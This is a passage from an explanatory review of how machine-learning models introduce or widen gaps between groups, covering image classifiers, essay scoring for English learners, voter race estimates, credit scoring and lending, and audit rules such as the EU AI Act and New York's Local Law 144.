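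A model's errors would normally make its outputs reveal less than the true labels, so Wang and colleagues also compared each model with true labels to which they had added random errors, matching the model's accuracy. Compared with these altered labels, the model's outputs gave the attacker an advantage of 20 points before balancing and 22 points after it. On COCO, the advantage was about ten points both before and after balancing.

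Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on things in the images that nobody had labelled. Suppose equal numbers of men and women cook in the training images, but children often appear in cooking scenes. A model may learn to associate children with cooking. If children also appear more often with women across all the images, the model will predict cooking too often for women. Researchers can balance the data for children only if someone has recorded which images contain them.

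These figures do not directly measure a selection gap, because a model could reveal gender through its scores while still predicting cooking equally often for men and women. The attacker also had more information when it examined a model, because it received the model's raw scores but only yes-or-no labels from the data. Wang and colleagues tested all their models on the original test images, whose correct labels still reveal something about gender. That could explain only a small part of the result for imSitu, but most of the advantage on COCO.

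In *DPA*, Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024) tested the idea of hidden cues by planting one. They trained a model to say whether a COCO image contained a sink, using 288 images for each combination of gender and answer. In some images, they set a single pixel to a value that indicated the right answer. They did this 5 to 20 percentage points more often for men than for women when the image contained a sink, and more often for women than for men, by the same range, when it didn't.

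On new images, the model was right about 55% of the time without the pixels and 71 to 75% of the time with them, so it had learned to rely on them. The pixels helped it find sinks in men's images and rule them out in women's, although the labels were perfectly balanced. As the difference in frequency grew, gender predicted the model's answers more accurately. This confirms that a hidden cue can have the suspected effect. It is weak evidence of how strong such cues are in ordinary photographs, because the researchers added this cue themselves and the model had learned almost nothing else.

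Tokas and colleagues also looked for natural cues. They took two image models pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained them further on 6,156 balanced COCO images. They also trained other versions on images with more and more of the person covered, and estimated how much each model relied on the rest of the image to predict gender. This reliance rose from 46% to 49% for one model and from 63% to 81% for the other. The labelled objects were equally common with men and women, so the models were using unlabelled ones, such as skis and ski poles. Pretraining did not prevent this, although predicting gender from a scene is a different task from predicting an outcome for a person.

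On balanced imSitu data, Tokas and colleagues measured how much better gender predicted the models' answers than it predicted the true labels. On a scale from −1 to 1, all nine models scored above zero but no higher than 0.0035. Their version of the leakage measure gave values even closer to zero. They calculated leakage differently from Wang and colleagues, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the contrast with the 22-point advantage suggests that the apparent size of the problem depends heavily on the measure.

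In their trial on COMPAS records, they kept 874 people for each combination of race (Black or white) and outcome (rearrest within two years or not), so the rearrest rate was 50% in both groups. A decision tree that used only age and four counts of earlier offences predicted rearrest for 34% of the white people and 46% of the Black people. The tree did not use race, so these features must still have differed between the groups after balancing.

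Balancing may even have widened the gap in predictions in this case. In the unbalanced records, 42% of white people and 56% of Black people were rearrested, a gap of 14 points. A tree trained on those records predicted rearrest for 45% and 51%, a gap of about seven points, compared with 11 for the tree trained on fair labels. The comparison is rough because the two trees made predictions about different sets of people. The counts also cover everyone in each data set, so they may include people whose records were used to train the trees.

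### When two groups share one model

A model can serve one group worse than another even without hidden cues. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (Bell and Sagun, 2022) gives the example of two groups of equal size, with cases plotted as points. A straight line separates favourable from unfavourable cases in one group, but the other needs a curved line. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so a network trained on both groups may fit the first well while sacrificing accuracy on the second.

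The second group would be harder to predict even with its own model. To find out whether sharing a model widens the accuracy gap between the groups, Bell and Sagun first train a separate model for each group and measure the gap on new cases. They then train one model on both groups and measure the gap again. The amplification factor is the second gap divided by the first. If separate models were right about 95% of men and 90% of women, and a shared model was right about 95% and 85%, the factor would be 2.

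In Bell and Sagun's main experiment, the groups were pairs of image classes. A neural network could easily tell flowers from aquatic mammals but had trouble telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores. Bell and Sagun combined the two pairs into one task, with flowers and medium-sized mammals under one label and aquatic mammals and carnivores under the other. The groups were the same size and had the same proportion of each label. A single network trained on both pairs eventually classified every training image correctly, but on new images it was less accurate for the difficult pair, and the difference in accuracy was larger than when each pair had its own network. This difference peaked early in training and then fell slightly.

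Bell and Sagun found the same pattern in two more realistic tasks. When a single model estimated people's ages from photographs, its accuracy differed more between racial groups than it did when each group had a separate model. The same was true across income levels for a model that identified household objects in people's homes.

Inspecting the data may not reveal which group will be difficult for a model. Bell and Sagun trained several kinds of model on the same image classes and found that the hardest pairs of classes differed from one kind to another. The distance between two classes' average images, a simple property of the data, explained only about 6% of the variation in difficulty between pairs. An auditor who wants to know how a model treats each group therefore has to test the trained model.

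*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* derives similar behaviour mathematically for ridge regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features and penalises large weights. One version allows the number of adjustable parameters to vary, to imitate changing the size of a simple neural network. The two groups are the same size but have different correct weights.

In one set of calculations, the data have three features for every four training records. Compared with a separate model for each group, a shared model generally widens the difference between the groups' errors when it has more parameters than training records, and narrows it when it has fewer. Longer training strengthens both effects, while a heavy penalty or very short training leaves the difference about the same as with separate models. Model size and training time can therefore change how unequal the errors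 are even when the data stay the same. The formulas cover errors in predicted numbers, not yes-or-no decisions.

The paper also includes an experiment in which sharing a model helped. A neural network was trained to identify whether handwritten digits were below five. Half of the digits, chosen at random, were red and the rest were green. In the training data, the researchers reversed 5% of the labels for red digits and 25% of those for green ones. A network trained only on green digits did much worse than one trained only on red digits. A shared network could learn the rule from the red digits and apply it to the green ones, so its errors were much more equal between the two colours. The same rule worked for both colours, whereas in Bell and Sagun's experiment the network had to learn a separate rule for each group.

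*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) reports that, in preliminary tests, training a separate classifier for each group made predictions worse for both groups because each classifier had fewer records to learn from.

### Which gaps more data can close

When a model makes more errors about one group, the source of those errors determines whether collecting more data will help. Chen and colleagues imagine training a model many times, each on a new sample from the same population, and split each group's expected error into three parts.

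| Part | What it measures | A common cause of differences between groups | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Errors that even the best prediction from these features would make | The features say less about one group | Collect additional features |
| Bias | Errors that arise because the model's typical prediction differs from the best one | The model is too rigid to fit both groups | Use a more flexible model |
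| Variance | Errors that arise because predictions change from sample to sample | One group has fewer records or more varied features | Collect more records |

"Bias" here is a statistical term and does not imply prejudice. The difference between the groups' error rates is

size of (difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance).

Consider an applicant with a 70% chance of doing well in a job. The best prediction is yes, which is wrong 30% of the time. If one training sample in five leads the model to say no instead, the expected error rises to 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 38%. More records would make the model's answer more stable and bring the error back towards 30%, but they could not reduce it further. That would take new information about the applicant. If most samples led the model to say no, its typical answer would be wrong, and the model would be biased for this applicant.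 (For yes-or-no predictions, Chen and colleagues weight the noise and variance terms, because an unstable prediction is sometimes right by luck.)

More records of the same kind can therefore remove differences in variance but not differences in noise. In the hiring program with high, middle and low test results, the whole difference between men's and women's error rates came from noise, because the program already used the true probabilities. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, a model can equalise expected errors only by using new information or by departing from the best available predictions, for example through random flips.

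In this analysis of the Adult data, a random forest that did not use sex as an input missed 39% of the men and 45% of the women who had high incomes. Among people without high incomes, it wrongly predicted a high income for 11% of men and 3% of women. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 records reduced the gap between men's and women's false negative rates by 40%.

For the Adult income data, Chen and colleagues estimate that unlimited data would still leave a gap between men and women of about four percentage points in false negative rates and eight in false positive rates. The false positive gap was already about eight points, so more records would hardly change it. Using one method, they estimated the noise at 10 to 19% for men and 4 to 7% for women. However, the labels were far from fair. Only about one woman in nine in the data has a high income, so predicting a low income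 for every woman would be right almost 90% of the time. The experiment therefore does not show how large the gaps would be if high incomes were equally common among men and women.

To decide which features to add, Chen and colleagues looked for groups in which the model's error rates for women and men were especially unequal. Among managers and executives, the model failed to identify 41% of high-income women but only 16% of high-income men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of high-income women and 46% of high-income men. They suggest that the recorded features explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that dividing managers into more specific occupations could help.

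Results differed on other data sets. When the researchers predicted book ratings from the text of reviews, the average squared error was 0.36 for books by women and 0.22 for books by men. They estimated that more reviews of authors of the less common sex might eliminate this difference, which suggests that variance caused it. They also predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes. The model's error rates for Hispanic and Black patients were very different, even though the base rates were nearly equal, with about 10% of Hispanic patients and 11% of Black patients dying in hospital. Additional training data reduced some of the differences between ethnic groups.

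### Whether to blame the data or the algorithm

Chen and colleagues argue that developers should often collect better data before they constrain a model to be fair, especially in medicine, where a less accurate prediction can harm patients. They attribute many gaps between groups to the data, but acknowledge that a model can also be too rigid to fit one group well.

In *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, Hooker (2021) objects to the common view that bias comes mainly from data. Real data are messy, and developers cannot foresee every problematic feature, so they cannot rely on repairing the data alone. Hooker adds that accuracy for underrepresented groups can be affected by choices about the model, such as how long to train it and whether to use differential privacy, a family of techniques that limit what a model can reveal about any individual in its training data.

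Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, adjusted the cut-off of an existing model without changing its training data or retraining it. The model had identified the people in COCO images as men 75.6% of the time, although the true figure was 71.2%. When they moved the cut-off so that the model would predict men at about the true rate, a standard measure of how much it exaggerated associations between gender and objects fell from 0.040 to 0.001. An earlier method designed to reduce this exaggeration had reached only 0.021. The measure compares the model's predictions with the associations in the data, so a low value is reassuring only if those associations are acceptable.

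Data Smart Schools' *Deb Raji on what ‘algorithmic bias’ is (… and what it is not)* (2021) adds a third source of bias, the setting in which people use a prediction. In Kentucky, judges more often overrode a recommendation to grant bail when the defendant was Black than when the defendant was white, so equal selection rates in a tool's output would not have produced equal decisions. Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, want researchers to look beyond bias to power, including the historical inequalities, working conditions and points of view that shape a data set. Balancing the labels does not address these influences, because someone has still decided which outcomes to record and which ones count as good.

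People disagree about whether to blame the data when a classifier trained on fair labels discriminates, partly because they mean different things by "data". Balancing makes the share of favourable labels equal in each group but does not make the features equally informative. In the first certificate example, the labels were fair, but the certificate was weaker evidence about women than about men. One could blame the data for lacking a better measure of women's ability, or the training objective for not accounting for how errors are distributed between men and women.

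## Measurements on real records

Models in use are rarely trained on fair labels. English learners get lower marks in science tests, and some groups of borrowers miss more payments than others, so part of any gap between groups in a model's predictions may come from the labels. A study of real records can therefore only subtract the gap in the labels from the gap in the predictions and attribute the rest to the model.

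This subtraction assumes the labels are correct, which people may dispute. A rater may mark down a good science answer because of its grammar. A missed payment enters a credit file only if the lender reports it, and a lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. If the labels are wrong about one group, the study overstates or understates how much the model is at fault.

### Science answers by English learners

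In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied automatic marking of the California Science Test. Grade 8 students write short answers, which human raters score 0, 1 or 2. About 14% of the answers come from students who are still learning English. Few of these answers earn the top mark, with a share of 3.76% on the median question and an average of 8.28% across questions.

Most questions have too few top-marked answers by learners to test a model reliably, so the researchers chose five questions with about 200,000 answers each, including about 30,000 by learners. They set aside 30% of the answers for validation and testing. To simulate a question with little data, they trained on only 1% of the rest, which was about 1,400 answers per question. About 210 of these were by learners, and only some 5 to 26 of the learners' answers had the top mark.

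They trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to predict the raters' marks. The model did not receive students' learner status, but their writing contains much of that information. Given two answers with the same mark, one by a learner and one by another student, a simple classifier identified the learner's answer about 80% of the time.

On all five questions, the model widened the gap between other students and learners in the share of top marks. The increase was 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, averaged over ten training runs, and was statistically significant each time. The gap in the raters' own marks was 11 to 29 times as large as this increase.

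Wang, Wu and colleagues blame the shortage of excellent answers by learners in the training data. With few of these, a model learns what an excellent answer looks like mainly from other students' writing. To test remedies, they added 20 top-marked learner answers to the training data for each question. Depending on the version, these were duplicates of existing answers, paraphrases by the language model GPT-4o, real answers from the unused data, or answers generated by their own method, BRIDGE. In BRIDGE, GPT-4o rewrote the scientific content of a non-learner's top-marked answer in the style of a learner, and a second model discarded results that did not resemble real students' work.

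The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the gap in top marks.

| Question | Nothing added | Duplicates | Paraphrases | BRIDGE answers | Real answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.07 | 0.82 | −0.14 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.21 | 1.32 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 2.00 | 2.23 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.19 | 1.42 | 0.50 | 1.31 |
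| Average | 1.19 | 1.17 | 1.31 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The BRIDGE answers reduced the added gap on four of the five questions and changed accuracy by at most about 0.2 points. The reductions were statistically significant on questions 1 and 5 but not on question 3.

If 8 of 210 learner answers had the top mark, adding 20 more top-mark answers raises the share from 4% to 12% (28 of 230). Duplicates raise the share by the same amount, but on average they barely changed the added gap. The BRIDGE answers therefore probably helped by giving the model new examples to learn from, not by making the labels more equal.

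But a shortage of examples may not be the whole cause, since twenty real answers barely helped on question 5 and did not help on question 4. The researchers also created much of the shortage by leaving out 99% of the training data, so their figures do not show how much a model trained on all of it would widen the gap.

### What rounding added in hospital, court and pay records

In the school study, the model's predicted marks already included any effect of rounding. Plecko and Bareinboim isolated that effect in three sets of records using the margin complement, which is the difference between a yes-or-no decision and the score behind it. They measured it separately for three parts of each gap: the protected attribute's direct effect, its effect through factors such as education or a diagnosis, and its association with background factors such as age.

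The first set of records came from intensive care at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. A model predicted which patients would die in hospital or stay in intensive care for more than ten days. The half with the highest scores would remain in the most acute unit. The direct effect of race made Black patients less likely than white patients to be in that half. Rounding enlarged this effect and the other two parts of the gap. The paper describes those two parts as favouring Black patients, but their signs are negative, which under its definitions would favour white patients, so their direction is unclear.

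Using the COMPAS records from Broward County, Plecko and Bareinboim imagined a court that detains everyone whose predicted risk of reoffending is above 50%. Rounding each predicted risk to a decision to detain or not widened the differences between white and non-white defendants that came from offence histories and background factors, and also contributed to the direct effect of race.

The third dataset covered US government employees in 2018. A model predicted each employee's probability of earning more than the median of $50,000, and a hypothetical department gave a bonus to everyone whose probability was above 50%. Rounding the predictions to yes or no in this way increased men's direct advantage, but it made no significant difference to the part of the gap that came through family status, education and type of work.

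In both the hospital and the court records, a few people accounted for much of the direct effect. An auditor who looked only at group averages would not identify them.

### Counting voters by their likeliest race

The voter study by Dong and colleagues measures rounding more directly, because the voters had stated their own race. The company TargetSmart sells a national voter file that gives each person's estimated probability of belonging to each of five racial or ethnic groups and labels the person with the most likely group. In North Carolina, the researchers compared these labels with what 6.4 million voters had written on their registration forms.

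| Group | Number labelled, compared with the number self-reported |
|---|---|
| Black | −28.2% |
| Native American | −32.8% |
| Asian | −20.1% |
| Hispanic | −14.9% |
| White | +10.1% |

The labels counted over 400,000 too few Black voters out of about 1.45 million, a shortfall of 28.2%. Adding up the probabilities instead of counting labels still gave a total that was 16.3% too low, because the model underestimated how many voters were Black. The other 11.9 percentage points came from assigning each voter to the most likely group.

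Most other states do not publish voters' own answers, so Dong and colleagues compared the labels there with the sums of the probabilities. The labels undercounted voters of colour in 48 of the 50 states. Hawaii and Washington, DC, were exceptions that fit the earlier explanation that rounding over-predicts the more common outcome. The largest group is Asian in Hawaii and Black in Washington, and the labels overcounted both. In New Mexico, however, the labels undercounted white voters, even though they were the largest group.

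Within North Carolina, the labels overstated the white share of mostly white counties. Some researchers try to avoid such errors by labelling only people who have at least an 80% probability of belonging to one group. In North Carolina, this threshold made the undercount worse and left 32% of voters without a label.

These errors can affect how organisations treat people, but they are not selection gaps, because a racial label is not itself a favourable or unfavourable decision. Political campaigns use the labels to decide whom to contact, and auditors use similar guesses to check lenders that do not record race. If the guesses label Black residents of mostly white areas as white, an audit may miss discrimination in those areas.

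### Credit scores that say less about some borrowers

The best evidence on unequal information comes from lending. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit files of 50 million Americans to property records, data on lenders, and a marketing database, which they used to estimate each person's race or ethnicity from their name and address. They tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default among people who applied for mortgages between 2009 and 2016.

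Rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on another loan or a credit card within two years. More than 90% of applicants had one. They mainly measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the score ranks a random person who repaid above a random person who defaulted. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for the rest.

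#### Where the noise comes from

One possible cause of the difference in accuracy is that a single formula fits the majority better. Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants and found the same difference. Training a separate model for each group, or giving the groups equal weight, barely changed it.

The contents of the credit files mattered more. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. Past defaults also made a file less informative. These differences in credit files explained about half of the accuracy gap between groups. Most of the rest of the gap occurred among people with no earlier default, perhaps because less stable incomes make a first default harder to predict.

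The cause can also sustain itself. People whom lenders reject cannot build up the repayment records that would make their next score more precise.

#### From noise to approvals

Lower accuracy alone is not enough to estimate how many people lose a mortgage, so Blattner and Nelson built a model of a lender that sees a noisy credit score and other noisy information, much like the employer with a test score in the economic models described earlier. They needed to know how risky the borrowers at the edge of approval were. Under a banking law, regulators periodically examine how much banks lend in poorer areas, and banks approve more loans there shortly before an examination. Blattner and Nelson used the default rate on those extra loans to measure the risk of people whom the bank would otherwise have narrowly rejected. If lenders' information were worthless, these borrowers would default no more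 often than the average borrower.

In the estimated model, the standard deviation of the noise in scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants. Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of others. If the scores were equally precise, the minority approval rate would rise by eight percentage points, closing about half of the gap. Nearly half of the increase would come from applicants whom lenders would have approved had they known the applicants' true risk.

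More precise scores would raise approvals for low-income applicants by only 0.8 points, because they would help some applicants but also lead lenders to reject others whom they now approve by mistake. Noise in the scores can therefore be large and still explain little of an approval gap.

These results come from a simulation and depend on its assumptions, including that risk and noise have bell-shaped distributions and that lenders compete perfectly. The evidence on borrowers at the edge of approval comes from refinancing loans in poorer areas. The simulation also leaves the groups' different default risks unchanged, and Blattner and Nelson note that labour-market discrimination may have contributed to those differences. The half of the gap they do not attribute to noise is therefore not necessarily fair.

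#### Whether a better model helps

In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) dispute the claim that better prediction methods can do little for these borrowers. Using quarterly credit files from a million US households between 2004 and 2015, they compared a conventional credit score with a machine learning model that used the same kind of information.

| Borrowers | AUC of the credit score | AUC of the new model |
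|---|---|---|
| Minority | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Other | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Lowest fifth by income | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Higher incomes | 0.87 | 0.91 |

The new model improved accuracy for everyone and roughly halved the difference in accuracy between minority and other borrowers. It gave less weight to the length of a person's credit history and was nearly as accurate for short histories as for long ones.

The two studies covered different populations and identified minorities differently. Blattner and Nelson studied mortgage applicants and estimated each person's race or ethnicity. Albanesi and Vamossy studied everyone with a credit file and counted people as minority if they lived in a postal area where most residents were Black or Hispanic. A model may outperform a conventional score by more in the wider population, which includes people with weaker credit files than mortgage applicants have.

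Greater accuracy also did not always raise minority borrowers in the rankings. In the full sample, the new model moved them up by about one percentile relative to others. In a smaller sample of mortgage borrowers whose race was recorded, it moved them down by about one percentile. Albanesi and Vamossy suggest that having a mortgage raises a person's conventional score and that the new model reduces this advantage.

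Even with good data, whether a credit score is judged biased depends on the test. *Credit Access in the United States* (Hendren, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) linked the credit records of more than 25 million Americans to census and tax data. Its abstract reports that different definitions of algorithmic bias gave opposite answers. Judged by calibration, scores differed less between groups than missed payments did. A 2026 version by Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues finds that gaps in scores by race and class appear by age 25 and come mainly from payments missed in early adulthood, which means that much of the gap is already in the labels.

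### A lender that ignores race and gender

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examines a US online lending platform whose software approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. The software does not receive applicants' race or gender. The data cover 79,251 three-year loans from 2019 and include all the information the platform used to assess risk.

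They compared the returns on loans to different groups. If a lender judges risk accurately and sets interest rates to match, loans to each group should earn about the same. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3 to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. The platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, and its targets for Black borrowers and for men were among the highest, so it had not planned these differences.

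The platform withheld its own risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a similar blind model on the same inputs. It underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. When they added race and gender as inputs, the predictions matched the actual default rates in every group. The AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have seen little sign of these errors.

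The same kind of error occurred in the music test, where a model without access to students' sex could not correct for what its inputs left out. But here the blind model made the groups look more alike than they were, rather than widening the gaps between them. Black borrowers and men defaulted more often than others, and the model understated those differences. Its introduced gap was negative, yet women paid more for their loans than their risk justified, so a smaller gap between groups is not always a sign of fair treatment.

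Coots and colleagues estimate that if the model included race and gender, approval rates would fall by three percentage points for Black applicants and rise by 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates for Black borrowers would rise by 0.8 percentage points. People who want accurate prices and people who want equal access to credit would disagree about whether these changes are an improvement.

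### Checking the data and checking the outputs

Checking the training labels cannot reveal an introduced gap, because the gap appears only in the model's predictions. The hiring company's records would pass this check, but checking the program's outputs would reveal its 25-point selection gap.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mainly requires checks on the data used to develop high-risk systems, including those that sort job applications or assess creditworthiness. Developers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. Other articles require developers to test the system itself, but a company that relied on equal base rates in its data could miss a gap like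 the hiring program's.

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test the tools' outputs each year, and must publish a summary. For sex and for race or ethnicity, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The hiring program would have a ratio of 0.5 for women, so the audit would show the gap. If a tool produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that uses a different cut-off may have a very different gap from the one in the audit.

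The New York law does not set a minimum ratio or require auditors to compare the tool's selections with the labels. An audit can therefore find a gap without showing whether the tool introduced it. To determine that, an auditor needs outcomes and predictions for the same people.

Coots and colleagues object similarly to ratios of approval rates in lending, since a low ratio may reflect a real difference in creditworthiness. Comparing default rates among approved borrowers can also mislead. Suppose a lender knows everyone's default risk exactly and approves everyone below 10%. If most approved borrowers in one group have a risk of 9% and most in another have a risk of 2%, the first group will default more often even though the lender applied the same standard to both. Comparing profits avoids this problem when prices reflect risk, but it leaves out people whom the lender unfairly rejected.

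### Whether a company may correct the gap

Besides disparate impact, US law restricts disparate treatment, which means basing a decision on a protected characteristic. In disparate-impact cases about lending, courts have accepted creditworthiness as a justification for a gap but rejected market forces. They had not yet applied these principles to algorithmic pricing, though Coots and colleagues expect the principles to apply.

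The online lender therefore has no easy remedy. With its blind model, it charges women more than their risk justifies, which could count as disparate impact. Adding gender to the model would correct this but would be disparate treatment. The lender could look for other information that explains the difference, but Coots and colleagues point out that nobody knows what that information would be or whether a lender could collect it.

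The Civil Rights Act of 1991 similarly forbids employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This rules out many of the group-specific thresholds described earlier.

Pressure to act on disparate impact has also weakened. In April 2025, the president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, though an order cannot repeal laws passed by Congress.

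Lenders also often lack the data for an audit. US law bars them from collecting the race or gender of people who apply for loans other than mortgages, so the platform had to estimate both from applicants' names and other details. Coots and colleagues used the estimated probabilities as weights and got similar results when they instead gave each person the most likely label. They cite research suggesting that such estimates can substantially understate racial disparities, so the true differences may be larger than those they found.
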